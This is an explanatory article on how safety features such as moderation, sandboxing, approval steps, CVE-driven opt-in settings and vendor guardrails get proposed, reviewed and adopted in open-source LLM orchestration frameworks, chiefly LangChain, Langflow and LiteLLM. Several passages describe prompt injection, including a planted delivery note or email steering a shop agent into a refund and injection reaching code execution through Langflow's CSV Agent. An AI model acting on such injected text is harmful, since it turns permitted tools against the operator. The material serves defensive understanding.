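# How safety features enter open-source LLM orchestration frameworks

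## What orchestration frameworks do and what counts as a safety feature

An orchestration framework is a library or tool for building applications that link language models to prompts, data, tools and each other. LangChain, LlamaIndex, AutoGen and Langflow are among the best known, and all four date from late 2022 or 2023. They are open source, so anyone can read the code, copy it and propose changes. A smaller group of maintainers can accept those changes and release new versions.

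In this setting, a safety feature is code that makes an application less likely to leak, publish or do something harmful. Some features check text, for instance by removing card numbers from a reply. Others restrict what the program can do, such as by holding a payment until a person approves it. Developers who build on a framework can write this code themselves, but many will use what the framework offers, often with the default settings.

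### One request, step by step

In a bare model call, a program sends text to a language model and gets text back. A reply such as "I have refunded your order" does not itself issue a refund. To build an application that can take such actions, a developer needs code that assembles the prompt, fetches data, acts on the model's output and keeps track of the conversation. Orchestration frameworks supply that code ready-made.

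Suppose an online shop builds an assistant with two tools, which are functions that a model can ask the program to run. One looks up an order and the other issues a refund. A customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for a refund.

1. **Prompt.** The framework combines the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool, and sends all of it to the model.
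2. **Model and tool call.** The model's output is not yet an answer. It is a structured request that names the look-up function and gives the order number.
3. **Tool result.** The program runs the look-up (the model itself runs nothing) and adds the order record to the list of messages.
4. **Model again.** The framework sends the longer list back. This time the output may be a call to the refund function, in which case the program runs that too and adds the result.
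5. **Answer.** When the output contains no more tool calls, the loop ends and the customer gets a reply.

LangChain's *create_agent*, the reference page for the framework's agent-building function, describes this cycle. An earlier version of LangChain's *Agents* explains that the loop can also end at an iteration limit, which prevents a model from calling tools forever.

The shop's assistant is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next step, often by calling tools. LangChain calls everything around the model in that loop the "harness", including the prompt, the tools and any extra code that shapes the model's behaviour. A chain, by contrast, is a fixed sequence of model calls and other steps, such as looking up an order and then summarising it, so developers know in advance which functions will run. With an agent, they know only which functions could run, because the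 choice depends on the text the model has read.

Some of that text comes from strangers. The order record might include a delivery note, and the model will read whatever someone types there. Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but treats as an instruction. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) lists webpages, documents, emails and code repositories among its usual carriers, and notes that an agent can make a tool call in response to the injected instruction. An instruction that would spoil one answer from a chatbot could therefore lead an agent to issue a refund at the shop's expense.

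### Checks on content and limits on action

A guardrail is a check that inspects, changes, blocks or pauses the input or output of a model or tool. Moderation and redaction are guardrails that check the content of text. Moderation classifies text as harmful or acceptable under a content policy. Redaction removes or masks particular items, usually personal data or passwords.

LangChain distinguishes between rule-based and model-based checks on text. Rule-based checks use keywords, patterns or explicit tests. They are fast, cheap and predictable, but they miss anything the rules don't cover. Model-based checks pass the text to a classifier or a second language model, which can catch subtler problems but adds time and cost to each request. LangChain's built-in detector for personal data covers email addresses, card numbers, IP addresses, hardware (MAC) addresses and URLs. It also checks card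 numbers with the Luhn test, a checksum that valid card numbers pass and most random strings of digits fail. Moderation usually needs a model because no similar calculation can determine whether a paragraph is cruel.

Limits on action work differently. They constrain what the program can do, whatever the text says:

- Approval pauses a step, such as the refund, until a person agrees to it.
- A sandbox runs code or commands in a closed-off environment, so that a bad command damages the sandbox and not the machine around it.
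- Permissions set out which tools, files, commands or web domains an agent may use. The strictest form is an allowlist, a list of what is permitted with everything else refused.
- Restricted loading governs what the framework will bring into a running program. Developers save prompts, chains and agents to files and load them again later, and some file formats can carry code that runs at the moment of loading. A restricted loader rebuilds only known, harmless kinds of object.

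The word "guardrail" is used for features on both sides of this division. LangChain counts human approval as a guardrail, which is reasonable because approval pauses what goes into a tool. But a moderation filter protects the shop only when it detects the problem, whereas approval protects the shop even when nobody has noticed anything odd in the text, as long as the approver is paying attention.

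Limits on action can be incomplete. Dai and colleagues reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, most of them finished applications rather than frameworks. In 152 they found several routes to similar powers. For example, a shell command and a file-editing tool can both overwrite a document, and a control on one may not restrict the other. The most common safeguard was some form of approval or authorisation, found in 137 of the 148 projects in which a model's chosen commands could alter the host machine. Of the same 148, 103 had sandboxing and 98 had permission rules. Redaction and other handling of secrets appeared in 99 of the 155 projects where credentials could leak through configuration. The study's categories do not include moderation because it was designed to examine control over agents' actions, not the text they produce.

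The two families also come about in different ways. Moderation gets added when somebody wants it enough to request it or write it. A loader that runs a stranger's code is a flaw in the framework itself, so it can receive a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) and a security advisory, which lists the affected versions and the fix. These put maintainers under a kind of pressure that a missing filter rarely creates.

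Developers added some limits on agents' actions after watching early agents misbehave. AutoGPT, an autonomous agent that drew enormous attention in April 2023, tended to get stuck in loops and use up its owner's paid model credit. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, argue that AutoGPT lost its early contributors because it predated safeguards such as loop termination and human checkpoints, which LangGraph and CrewAI later treated as core design principles. Their chronology is useful, but the causal claim is less certain because it rests on figures for how many contributors came back, and people abandon fashionable projects for many reasons.

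### The main frameworks

Companies run most of the large frameworks. People usually measure a framework's size by its GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks on the site where these projects keep their code. These counts go out of date quickly. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reported 119,000 stars for LangChain in January. By 19 October, the *langchain-ai/langchain* page (2026) on Star History, a site that tracks star counts, showed 148,100.

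| Framework | Who runs it | What it is for | Stars | Source and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | DataStax, which IBM agreed to buy in February 2025 | Building agents and workflows on a visual canvas, with little code | 156,200 | Star History, 30 October 2026 |
| LangChain | LangChain | General-purpose building blocks for chains, agents and tools | 148,100 | Star History, 19 October 2026 |
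| CrewAI | CrewAI | Teams of agents with assigned roles | 60,800 | Star History, 12 November 2026 |
| AutoGen | Microsoft | Agents that work together by conversing | 57,800 | Star History, 10 May 2026 |
| LlamaIndex | LlamaIndex | Connecting models to outside documents and data | 48,500 | Star History, 13 April 2026 |
| LangGraph | LangChain | Longer-running agents, laid out as a graph of steps | 28,400 | Star History, 5 April 2026 |
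| Semantic Kernel | Microsoft | Adding models to existing business software | 27,400 | Zhang and colleagues, 10 March 2026 |
| Haystack | deepset | Document search and question answering | 23,200 | Liu and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Microsoft | Agents and multi-step workflows | 14,700 | Star History, 22 November 2026 |

The ranking by stars may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues checked each star for three warning signs: an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, and a burst of at least 50 stars for the project within the hour. Stars with two or more signs made up 27.7% of Langflow's total. They could not tell whether these stars came from organised promotion or real excitement about the IBM deal. LangChain had fewer stars than Langflow but more code contributors, with 5,362 by March 2026 compared with Langflow's 707.

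Who runs a project matters for safety because it affects who can approve changes. The company behind LangChain announced a $125 million funding round on the day it released version 1.0, as its investor Huang wrote in *LangChain*. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that only 1.2% of the framework's early contributors worked at the company. At Microsoft Agent Framework, 58% of early contributors showed signs of a Microsoft affiliation.

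Microsoft (2026) describes Agent Framework as the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. The two older projects still receive bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features, according to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*. Developers who stay with AutoGen, which has almost four times as many GitHub stars as Agent Framework, can therefore expect repairs to its existing protections but probably not new ones.

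### From issue to release

LangChain's personal data detector doesn't cover phone numbers by default, but a developer might want to add them.

The first step is normally an issue, a public report or request on the project's GitHub page. Other users can comment, and a maintainer can agree, refuse or not reply. The contributor then writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for review. For anything larger than a small fix, such as a moderation system, LangChain wants a maintainer to approve the approach and assign the issue to the contributor before the pull request is opened.

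Reviewers read the code and ask for changes, and automated tests check that nothing else has broken. If a maintainer is satisfied, they merge the change into the project's main copy. LangChain asks contributors to include a phrase such as "Fixes" and the issue's number in the pull request, so that GitHub closes the issue when the maintainer merges the change. This also links the original request to the resulting code, and researchers depend heavily on such links.

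Merged code does not reach most users until a maintainer releases it by publishing a numbered version to a package registry, the public store from which developers install libraries. LangChain's older documentation for its JavaScript version describes an ad hoc process with very frequent releases. An existing application gets a new feature only when its own developer upgrades. After the upgrade, an opt-in feature stays off until someone turns it on, while an opt-out feature is on until someone turns it off.

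Some features never take this route. LangChain does not accept new integrations (connectors to outside products and services) into its own repositories, so their developers must publish them separately. A company that sells a moderation service can still offer a LangChain connector, but the discussion and review will happen outside LangChain's repositories.

### What the public record leaves out

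Issues, pull requests and commits (saved changes to the code) make open-source projects unusually easy to study. But they record only part of how safety features come about, and some parts are more likely to be missing than others.

Vulnerability reports are the most obvious gap in the public record. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the maintainers privately, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes weaknesses in four agent systems that were disclosed privately to the maintainers. Outsiders may later see an advisory or a brief commit message, but not the exchange that led to it or the reports that maintainers rejected.

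Conversations inside companies are just as hard to see. When the maintainers are colleagues, they can settle a default in a meeting or a chat channel before opening the pull request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that data from commits and issues can miss the reasons behind a design. Zhang and colleagues note that businesses often keep private copies of public repositories, so a bank that uses a framework could add strict approval rules to its copy without leaving any public trace.

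Issue trackers do not capture every request for a safety feature. A developer who wants redaction and does not find it may write twenty lines of code or complain on a forum instead of filing an issue. For a similar reason, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security concerns about the personal-assistant framework OpenClaw, drew on Reddit discussions as well as GitHub issues. LangChain describes issue boards as a way to allocate maintainers' attention, not a catalogue of every defect, and its maintainers may close a report from an automated code scanner unread if they suspect that nobody has checked it.

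Researchers lose more data when they keep only issues with a linked pull request. Liu and colleagues, who mainly study how eight of these projects maintain their code, used this filter to reduce 10,813 closed issues to 4,731. The filter is sensible for studying repairs, but it removes much of the material relevant to safety features, because requests that maintainers declined often have no pull request. It also affects projects unevenly. It kept 511 of LangChain's 558 closed issues but only 1,405 of Haystack's 3,939.

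Finally, code in a repository is evidence that a safeguard exists, not that it works. Dai and colleagues make this caveat about their own counts, and their figures on testing support it. Of the 157 projects they reviewed, 95 had some kind of security or safety test, but only 8 had tests for prompt injection or similar deliberate attacks.

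## Who proposes safety features, and why

Safety features reach orchestration frameworks by at least four routes. A model provider's usage policy can create a need for one, a user can ask for one, a vulnerability report can make one necessary, and a vendor can write one so that developers can use its product. The routes overlap. A user may ask for a sandbox because of a problem that a security database later lists as a vulnerability, and a company that sells sandboxes may eventually provide it.

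### A provider's usage policy

On 10 December 2022 Harrison Chase, who created LangChain, committed a moderation feature to the framework as change #299. *add moderation chain* (Chase, 2022) added 519 lines across three files. Of these, 435 are in a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable examples. Another 82 define the feature itself, a class named OpenAIModerationChain, and the last two let developers import it along with LangChain's other chains. The change contains no automated tests.

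The commit message is only a title, so the notebook is the best evidence of Chase's motive. In it, Chase wrote that some providers prohibit developers and their end users from generating certain harmful content, citing OpenAI and linking to its usage policy. Chase added that developers might therefore want to attach a moderation chain to comply, "and to just generally prevent your application from being harmful". The chain gave developers who used OpenAI's models a convenient way to follow its rules, but nothing in the change suggests that OpenAI asked for it.

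The code works like this:

1. When a developer creates the chain, the code looks for an OpenAI access key and OpenAI's Python package. If one is missing, it stops with an error.
2. The chain takes a piece of text, which can be a user's message or a model's output, and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service.
3. The service returns a result that includes a true-or-false field, "flagged".
4. If the field is false, the chain passes the text on unchanged.
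5. If the field is true, the chain drops the text and passes on a fixed sentence: "Text was found that violates OpenAI's content policy."
6. A developer can set an option so that the chain raises an error in step 5 instead, which the application then has to handle.

Chase demonstrated this with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. The prompt set up a repeat-after-me game in which the next line was a threat. The model repeated the threat, and the moderation chain replaced it with the fixed sentence.

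The replacement is an ordinary string in place of the answer, and the rest of the program gets no separate signal that anything went wrong. This hardly matters at the end of a chain, because a person will read the sentence. But if a developer puts the moderation chain before the model to check user input, the model receives the fixed sentence as if the user had written it and will probably reply to it. Chase recognised that applications would differ and wrote that there was "not one best way to handle it". The notebook shows how to write a custom version with a different message, although the example message repeats the offending text in full.

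The class has a setting for the moderation model's name, but the code never sends that name to OpenAI, so changing the setting has no effect.

OpenAI supplied both the policy and the classifier, and the warning mentioned OpenAI by name. Developers using another company's model could still add the chain, but they would need an OpenAI key, and the classifier would apply OpenAI's rules. This suited a small project like LangChain, which didn't have to train a classifier or write a content policy. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the service is still free, and OpenAI now encourages developers to use the results to enforce their own application's policy. OpenAI's own guardrails library includes a similar check, which flags violations of OpenAI's usage policies and scores each category of harm, according to the library's *Moderation* page.

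LangChain kept the original reasoning for years. *Moderation chain*, a later page in its documentation, still lists compliance with providers' rules as the first reason to use the feature, though it no longer names OpenAI in that sentence. LangChain's *OpenAIModerationChain* reference page shows that the class is now in langchain-classic, a package for older components.

None of these safety features moderated anything unless a developer added them. In an example from LangChain's version 0.1 documentation, a prompt and a model form a working chain with no filter. The model repeats an insult, and the developer then adds the moderation chain to the end by hand. A developer who stopped after the first half would have had an unmoderated application and no warning.

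A content policy gave LangChain a reason to check for hateful text, but not for other dangers, such as a maths helper that could run commands on the developer's machine. The file in which Chase listed the moderation chain already imported LLMMathChain and PALChain, both of which ran Python code written by a model, as GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) and OSV's *langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) later recorded. The people who raised that problem were mostly users.

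### A user's request

In 2023, a user opened issue #5294 on LangChain's GitHub page about Python's exec function, which runs a string of text as a program. LangChain's maintainers had already removed exec from LLMMathChain and replaced it with numexpr, a library that evaluates mathematical expressions and little else.

#5294 pointed out that exec was still in use elsewhere, in the tools behind LangChain's data-frame agents. A data frame is a table held in a program's memory. When someone asks a data-frame agent a question, such as which product sold best in March, the model writes Python code and the agent runs it. Anyone who can influence the question can therefore influence the code. If the agent runs on a company's server, that person may be able to run commands there.

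LangChain's maintainers had built the agents this way on purpose, and their documentation warned that model-generated code could be harmful. But the author had found several projects using the agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and demo apps for anyone to try, so the warning had evidently not kept the agents off public servers.

The author doubted that the fix for the maths chain would work here. Arithmetic needs only a narrow evaluator, but a data-frame agent needs Pandas, which can read and write files, so even an agent restricted to Pandas commands could do damage. The author therefore asked LangChain to put more emphasis on the security risks of model-written code, a modest request that would not have changed how any agent worked.

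Other users wanted a sandbox. In *Simulate sandbox execution of bash code or python code* (issue #2301), cangcang-zcr proposed running the code inside Docker, which keeps a program in a container separate from the rest of the machine. The user had built a small demonstration, in which a LangChain tool sent code to a service inside the container to be run, and asked whether this approach was feasible. The issue has no label, assignee or linked pull request.

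Issue #5388 proposed wasm-exec, a package that runs Python inside WebAssembly, a restricted environment originally designed for web browsers. The package's developer first planned to submit it as a pull request to LangChain, but published it separately because the problems with Python's exec function affect the whole language. Publishing it separately probably made sense for the package, but it meant that LangChain's users would benefit only if the maintainers chose to adopt an outside dependency.

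They did not adopt it. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, which Dan Leininger published in April 2024, traces what happened to these requests. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, had been experimenting with a LangChain data-frame agent to answer questions about its ratings. It hired the security firm Include Security to look for problems, and the firm's consultants read #5294, #5388 and an older issue about the maths chain, #1026. Contributors had discussed a restricted version of Python, a stripped-down container and WebAssembly. They then stopped commenting, and a bot named dosubot closed all three issues.

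The recorded reason for closing #5388 is inactivity. Include Security found no resolution and no discussion of how LangChain might incorporate the proposed fixes. It blamed bots that close difficult security issues to keep a tracker tidy, and considered this a major concern for open-source projects. This criticism is a little too harsh on #1026, since the maintainers fixed the maths chain by switching to numexpr, but it seems fair for the data-frame agents and the WebAssembly proposal. A maintainer may well have had good reasons to avoid wasm-exec, such as the burden of supporting a young package, but the proposer can't address those reasons if a bot's closing message doesn't state them.

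LangChain's maintainers did act on the data-frame agents in October 2023, when eyurtsev (2023) merged a change titled *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents*, with a message stating that the code "can only be run safely with appropriate sandboxing". The code remained available in a separate experimental package. The message was largely consistent with what users had been saying, but the change left each developer to find a sandbox. It is unclear whether #5294 influenced the decision, because the message links to a different discussion, #11680.

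Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed to run model-written code at all and began testing other approaches. It had the money to hire specialists who could read the source code and old issues. A hobbyist with an app on Hugging Face would have been more likely to see a closed issue and assume somebody had dealt with it.

### A vulnerability report

After merging the October change, eyurtsev added a CVE number to its title. The number linked the change to public vulnerability databases, giving it an audience of security teams and automated scanners that an ordinary issue doesn't have.

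A CVE can also specify the missing safety feature quite precisely. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-53* (2024), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, concerns LangChain's experimental package. Versions before 0.0.61 gave access to a Python REPL, an interpreter that runs code as it receives it, "without an opt-in step". The package was designed to run code, but the reported flaw was that a developer could get this ability without explicitly choosing it. LangChain's maintainers added the step in version 0.0.61. According to the entry, an earlier fix, for CVE-2024-27444, had been incomplete.

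Issue #5294 and the CVE both concerned LangChain components that ran Python code, and both acknowledged that some developers would want to keep running it. The issue requested greater emphasis on the risk and got a message from a bot. The CVE led to a setting that developers have to turn on before the code will run, which is a more forceful warning than a paragraph in the documentation. The comparison is imperfect because more than a year of complaints and other CVEs came between the two, and the maintainers may have been ready to act anyway.

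Security scanners also put pressure on projects to change. Many companies use them to check every library in an application against the vulnerability databases, so one entry can produce alerts for developers who never use the affected component. LangChain's *Remove Python REPL from community* (change #22904) took the interpreter out of a widely shared package of integrations. Developers who still tried to import it got an error message explaining that it had been removed because security scanners flagged it, and directing them to the version still available in the experimental package. The removal left developers who had never used the interpreter with fewer warnings to investigate.

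A later report concerned how Langflow, the visual builder, used LangChain's opt-in setting, "allow_dangerous_code". Langflow's developers had hardcoded the setting to true in the CSV Agent, a component that answers questions about a file of tabular data. OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026) explains that an attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run Python code and operating-system commands on the server, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. Langflow fixed the flaw in version 1.8.0, according to Rapid7, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities.

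LangChain's maintainers intended the setting to make a developer stop and think. Langflow's developers made the choice for all their users, so people building applications on Langflow's canvas never had to consider it. This problem was addressed only after a second vulnerability report, against a different project.

### A vendor's integration

Companies that sell guardrails want developers to use them with popular frameworks, so they often write the connecting code themselves. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, is one example. Its *Guardrails* documents middleware for LangChain agents. Middleware attaches extra code at fixed points in an agent's run, such as before each model call or around each tool.

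UiPath provides five ready-made classes, which cover personal data, harmful content, user prompts designed to subvert the model, intellectual property in the model's output, and rules that the developer writes. To use one, a developer imports it from UiPath's package and adds it to a list when creating the agent with LangChain's create_agent function. The developer also chooses whether to log a problem that a check finds, block the step, or send the problem to a person. In UiPath's own example, the personal-data checks only log a warning, while the checks for violent content and hostile prompts block the step.

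A guardrail can depend closely on a vendor's other products. UiPath's option to involve a person, for example, suspends the agent and creates a review task in a UiPath app, which the customer must first publish on UiPath's platform. A reviewer can approve, edit or reject the content, and the agent then continues or stops. The class for custom rules, by contrast, runs inside the developer's own program and calls no outside service.

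UiPath distributes this code in its own package, in line with LangChain's policy on new integrations, so LangChain's maintainers do not have to review it. The maintainers had already provided the extension points that the code uses.

LiteLLM has handled vendors differently. It is a gateway, a server that passes requests from applications to model providers, so it can apply a guardrail to all of that traffic in one place. In December 2026 LiteLLM's list of guardrails had 53 entries, more than 40 of which connect to a named outside product. The vendors include large companies such as Microsoft, Google, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, and specialist firms such as Lakera and HiddenLayer. OpenAI's moderation service, the only option in Chase's original chain, is one of the entries. LiteLLM uses the term "guardrail" somewhat loosely, since two of the entries compress or remove old material to save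 on model costs.

A vendor can add its product to LiteLLM's built-in integrations by contributing code. LiteLLM's *Adding a New Guardrail Integration* lists the steps: create a folder with two files, write a class that checks text and raises an error when the text breaks a rule, add the product to the list of supported types, and write tests. The vendor then waits for LiteLLM's maintainers to review and merge the pull request. Whenever its product changes, the vendor has to update the code, which may mean waiting on another pull request.

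In November 2025, LiteLLM contributor krrishdholakia (2025) opened pull request #17175 to let vendors skip this process. Under the arrangement described in LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, the vendor runs a web service that accepts requests in a standard format. LiteLLM extracts the text and images from a request and sends them to that service. The service can let the request through, block it, or return an altered version, for example with a social security number masked. LiteLLM then enforces the result.

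LiteLLM's maintainers review the connection once, and any vendor can then use it without opening an issue or a pull request. This makes it much quicker to add a guardrail, but the maintainers no longer see the code that makes the guardrail's decisions. A company that wants to know how well a product detects prompt injection has to test it or take the vendor's word. LiteLLM also sends the vendor's service the text of the conversation, and may include the user's email address. Some vendors reduce this privacy risk by letting customers host the service themselves.

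Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guardrails for AI systems, supports LiteLLM through the generic connection and does not appear on LiteLLM's list. NeuralTrust instead uses a file that customers add to their own copy of the gateway. The company acknowledges in its documentation that this file cannot inspect traffic that an application sends directly to a model provider or shell commands that an agent runs on a developer's computer.

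LiteLLM still suggests a pull request for products that need deeper access to its internals, and for vendors that want "to be featured as a built-in provider". Being featured has some value. In the *v1.83.10* release notes, LiteLLM announced its integration of PromptGuard, a product that detects prompt injection, alongside the gateway's own new features. LiteLLM *v1.81.14* introduced the "Guardrail Garden", a catalogue in which administrators can browse built-in and partner guardrails by purpose and install them in a few clicks.

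Vendors have also supplied the sandboxes that LangChain's users were asking for. *Add Riza Python/JS code execution tool* (change #23995) added two tools that send model-written code to Riza, a service that runs it in an isolated environment. The company's Twitter account is credited in the description, so the proposal probably came from Riza. LangChain also published its own sandbox, which used WebAssembly, the technology proposed in issue #5388. It archived that project on 14 January 2026 and now recommends outside sandbox services or the code-execution features that model providers sell.

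## How proposed safety changes are reviewed and accepted

LangChain's maintainers discuss new features and documentation in public pull requests, but handle vulnerabilities privately until they publish a fix. Jinja2, a language for writing prompt templates, has come up in both kinds of review, so the two can be compared fairly directly.

### In public: pull request #36642

Anyone can read a pull request on LangChain's GitHub page, and anyone with an account can comment. The comments stay on the page, next to the lines they concern.

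Kennedy (2026), a member of LangChain's GitHub organisation, opened #36642, *docs: security add threat models for langchain-core and langchain_v1*, on 9 April 2026. A threat model documents what a system should protect, where untrusted data enters it, and which risks its owners accept. Kennedy proposed one for langchain-core, the package the rest of LangChain builds on, and one for the main langchain package. Neither would change how any code runs. Kennedy used AI agents to generate both, and wrote that all the findings had been checked against the source code.

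The drafts describe 14 threats, plus eight suspected problems that Kennedy investigated and dismissed. The drafts report that one of LangChain's tools passes model-written commands to the operating system's shell without checking them. This is deliberate, because a separate execution policy is supposed to isolate the commands. A file search can follow a link out of the folder it is meant to stay in. When a person reviews an agent's tool call, they can change the tool's name and inputs to anything, and LangChain does not check the result.

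The langchain-core draft also lists assumptions about developers, including one about Jinja2. Another is that developers are responsible for loading saved LangChain objects only from trusted sources, a sensitive issue after a critical flaw in how LangChain loads such objects.

A prompt template is text with gaps, such as "Summarise {document}", which the program fills in at run time. Jinja2 templates can also contain loops and conditions, and can reach into the data that the program passes to them. This is convenient for developers writing their own templates, but it makes templates from strangers dangerous. LangChain blocks Jinja2 when it loads prompts from files, but developers can still use it in their own code, where it runs in Jinja2's built-in sandbox. Kennedy's draft mentioned this sandbox and added that developers who opt in accept the remaining risk that someone will bypass it.

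Eugene Yurtsev (eyurtsev), the maintainer who had deprecated the data-frame agents in 2023, objected that the sandbox "isn't that sandboxed", that most users don't know this, and that it is safer to assume Jinja2 is dangerous with untrusted input. The draft accurately acknowledged that the sandbox could fail, but a developer skimming a list of protections might well see "sandbox" and stop worrying.

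Yurtsev's other objection, made twice, was about code that guards against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a program to fetch private network addresses. Kennedy had listed this code as in scope, and Yurtsev replied that it was an internal interface. This objection is more debatable, because developers rely on features that use the code even though they aren't meant to call it directly.

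Yurtsev promised a more thorough review the next day. On 13 April the pull request was still open, and Kennedy had not revised it since the review. LangChain did merge a document of this kind in quickjs-rs, a smaller repository, according to CodSpeed's *docs(security): add threat model and README security guidance*.

LangChain directs security researchers to its threat models to find out which risks it has already accepted, so a sentence there that assigns a risk to developers can become a reason to reject a later vulnerability report.

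### In private: from report to advisory

LangChain now takes vulnerability reports through Intigriti, a company that runs disclosure programmes. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher submits a report and agrees not to discuss the vulnerability without written consent.
2. Intigriti verifies the submission. LangChain then aims to validate it within two working days for a critical flaw, five for a high-severity one and fifteen for anything less serious.
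3. If LangChain accepts the report, its maintainers write a fix.
4. The maintainers merge and release the fix, and publish an advisory on the repository's GitHub page.
5. The researcher can then tell the story, if LangChain agrees. Cyata, a security company, published its researcher's account of the object-loading flaw the day after LangChain's advisory.

Until the fix is published, only the researcher, Intigriti and LangChain can raise objections. One drawback of this secrecy is that nobody asks developers whether the fix will break their applications.

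In November 2025, LangChain fixed a security flaw in its templates through a pull request whose page shows no human review. The flaw let attackers who could write a whole template, not just the values inserted into it, read the internals of Python objects. In some applications this could expose environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Yurtsev (2025) opened pull request #34035, *fix(core): fix validation for input variables in f-string templates*, on 19 November, and later marked it as ready for review and merged it within the same minute. All 96 automated checks passed, and the only comment came from a bot that measures performance. Colleagues may have reviewed the code privately beforehand. LangChain published its advisory on 20 November, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025).

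The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026), is much more informative than the pull request. It explains the cause, which applications are at risk, and what changed in each of LangChain's three template formats. F-string templates, the simplest kind, had a clear vulnerability, and LangChain now allows only plain variable names in them. The maintainers restricted the other two formats, Mustache and Jinja2, as an extra precaution.

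The Jinja2 restriction blocked templates from reading any attribute of an object, including harmless ones such as the text of a message. This broke templates that developers were already using, and LangChain restored the old behaviour in langchain-core 1.1.3. A public review might have caught the problem, since any developer with an affected template could have pointed it out. Only the f-string repair needed secrecy, and the Jinja2 restriction could have waited for its own public pull request because it did not address a direct vulnerability.

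### What counts as a vulnerability

Before LangChain fixes a flaw privately, it must accept responsibility for it. It accepts flaws in a project's default behaviour and commonly used configurations, as well as leaked credentials and supply-chain attacks, such as malicious code added to a release. It excludes flaws in a developer's own code, deprecated features and example applications. It also excludes flaws that appear only when a developer relaxes a secure default. Under that rule, Langflow was responsible for the flaw in its CSV Agent, because it had switched on LangChain's dangerous-code setting for everyone.

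Under these rules, prompt injection counts only as a way to exploit a flaw in the framework's code, not as a vulnerability in itself. If a malicious email causes an agent to send a refund with a permitted tool, LangChain will treat that as the application developer's responsibility.

LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model may use any access it has in any way the permissions allow. An agent that only needs to read a database, for example, should have read-only credentials, and an agent that handles files should be confined to one directory, preferably inside a container. LangChain also recommends combining several protections, since none is perfect. The advice is sensible, but it leaves developers with a lot to do.

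LangChain's older policy went further in one respect, treating code with a security notice in its documentation as probably out of scope, subject to a case-by-case decision. A maintainer could therefore deal with a risk by documenting it, then point to the documentation when somebody reported the risk as a flaw.

Deepagents, a second framework run by LangChain, divides responsibility in much the same way. Kennedy drafted a threat model for it in March 2026, in pull request #1639. The draft excludes prompt injection that leads an agent to run tools, on the grounds that the project controls neither the model nor the text it reads. Under the draft, the project's responsibility ends at providing human approval as the default control. One reviewer questioned the exclusion because prompt injection affects so many other components. Kennedy replied that developers can choose any model, so LangChain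 can't guarantee how a model will behave.

That seems right but incomplete. A framework's maintainers can't promise that every model will resist manipulation, but they decide which tools an agent gets and which calls need approval, so they can limit what any manipulated model does. The draft credits them with the approval step but treats everything beyond it as someone else's responsibility.

Most reports fail under LangChain's rules. By 5 December 2026 LangChain had accepted 25 of the 190 submissions to its Intigriti programme, or 13%, though some of the rest were probably still awaiting a decision. An older record gives more detail. Huntr, a bug bounty site that LangChain used before, lists 50 reports with dates from January 2024 to July 2025:

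| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received a CVE | 10 |
| Informative (noted, but no CVE) | 15 |
| Not applicable | 10 |
| Duplicate | 5 |
| Spam | 3 |
| Closed by the reporter | 1 |
| Pending | 6 |

These outcomes reflect the prompt injection rule. A report of prompt injection leading to code execution was marked only "informative", while one describing prompt injection that exploited GraphCypherQAChain, a component that queries databases, received a CVE. Other decisions are harder to predict. In February 2024 a report about SSRF in LangChain's web request tools was marked "not applicable", but in June 2025 a report about SSRF in RequestsToolkit, which provides such tools, received a CVE with a high severity rating. The two reports may have differed in ways that aren't clear from their titles.

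### AI-written contributions and reviewers' time

Both kinds of review depend on a few people having time to read submissions. On 3 December 2026 alone, LangChain closed at least five Intigriti reports and accepted one. AI has made reviewing harder because people can now produce a plausible report or pull request with very little effort.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines how open-source projects have responded to AI-generated contributions. The researchers searched 800 of the most popular GitHub repositories for explicit rules on such contributions and found 37 projects that had them, then found 30 more by following links from those rules. The 67 projects span open-source software generally, not just orchestration frameworks. Because the researchers looked for projects with rules, their counts don't measure how common such rules are.

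The complaint found most consistently about code contributions was that AI makes pull requests easier to write but not easier to review. Maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a tool for customising the command line, wrote that "review is the bottleneck. Not code generation." Neat code and passing tests also became less reliable as signs of quality. The Metasploit security project described some AI-assisted submissions as "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". This is a particular worry for safety features, because a guardrail that doesn't work looks much like a working one that hasn't had anything to block.

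Yang and colleagues sorted the projects by their main approach:

- 14 treated some or all AI-generated work as inadmissible, often because of doubts about copyright.
- 40 allowed it under special conditions, such as disclosure and a human who can explain the code.
- 13 relied on the same quality standards for all contributions, whoever or whatever wrote them.

Yang and colleagues also identified 12 more specific strategies. Jaeger, a monitoring tool, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. The language-model project llama.cpp requires a working demonstration with each vulnerability report. The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports because the money encouraged people to invent flaws. These policies save reviewers time but make contributing harder. A newcomer has to wait to open more pull requests, and a researcher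 who correctly suspects a flaw but hasn't proved it may not get a hearing. Yang and colleagues studied the published rules and did not measure whether maintainers enforce them or whether they work.

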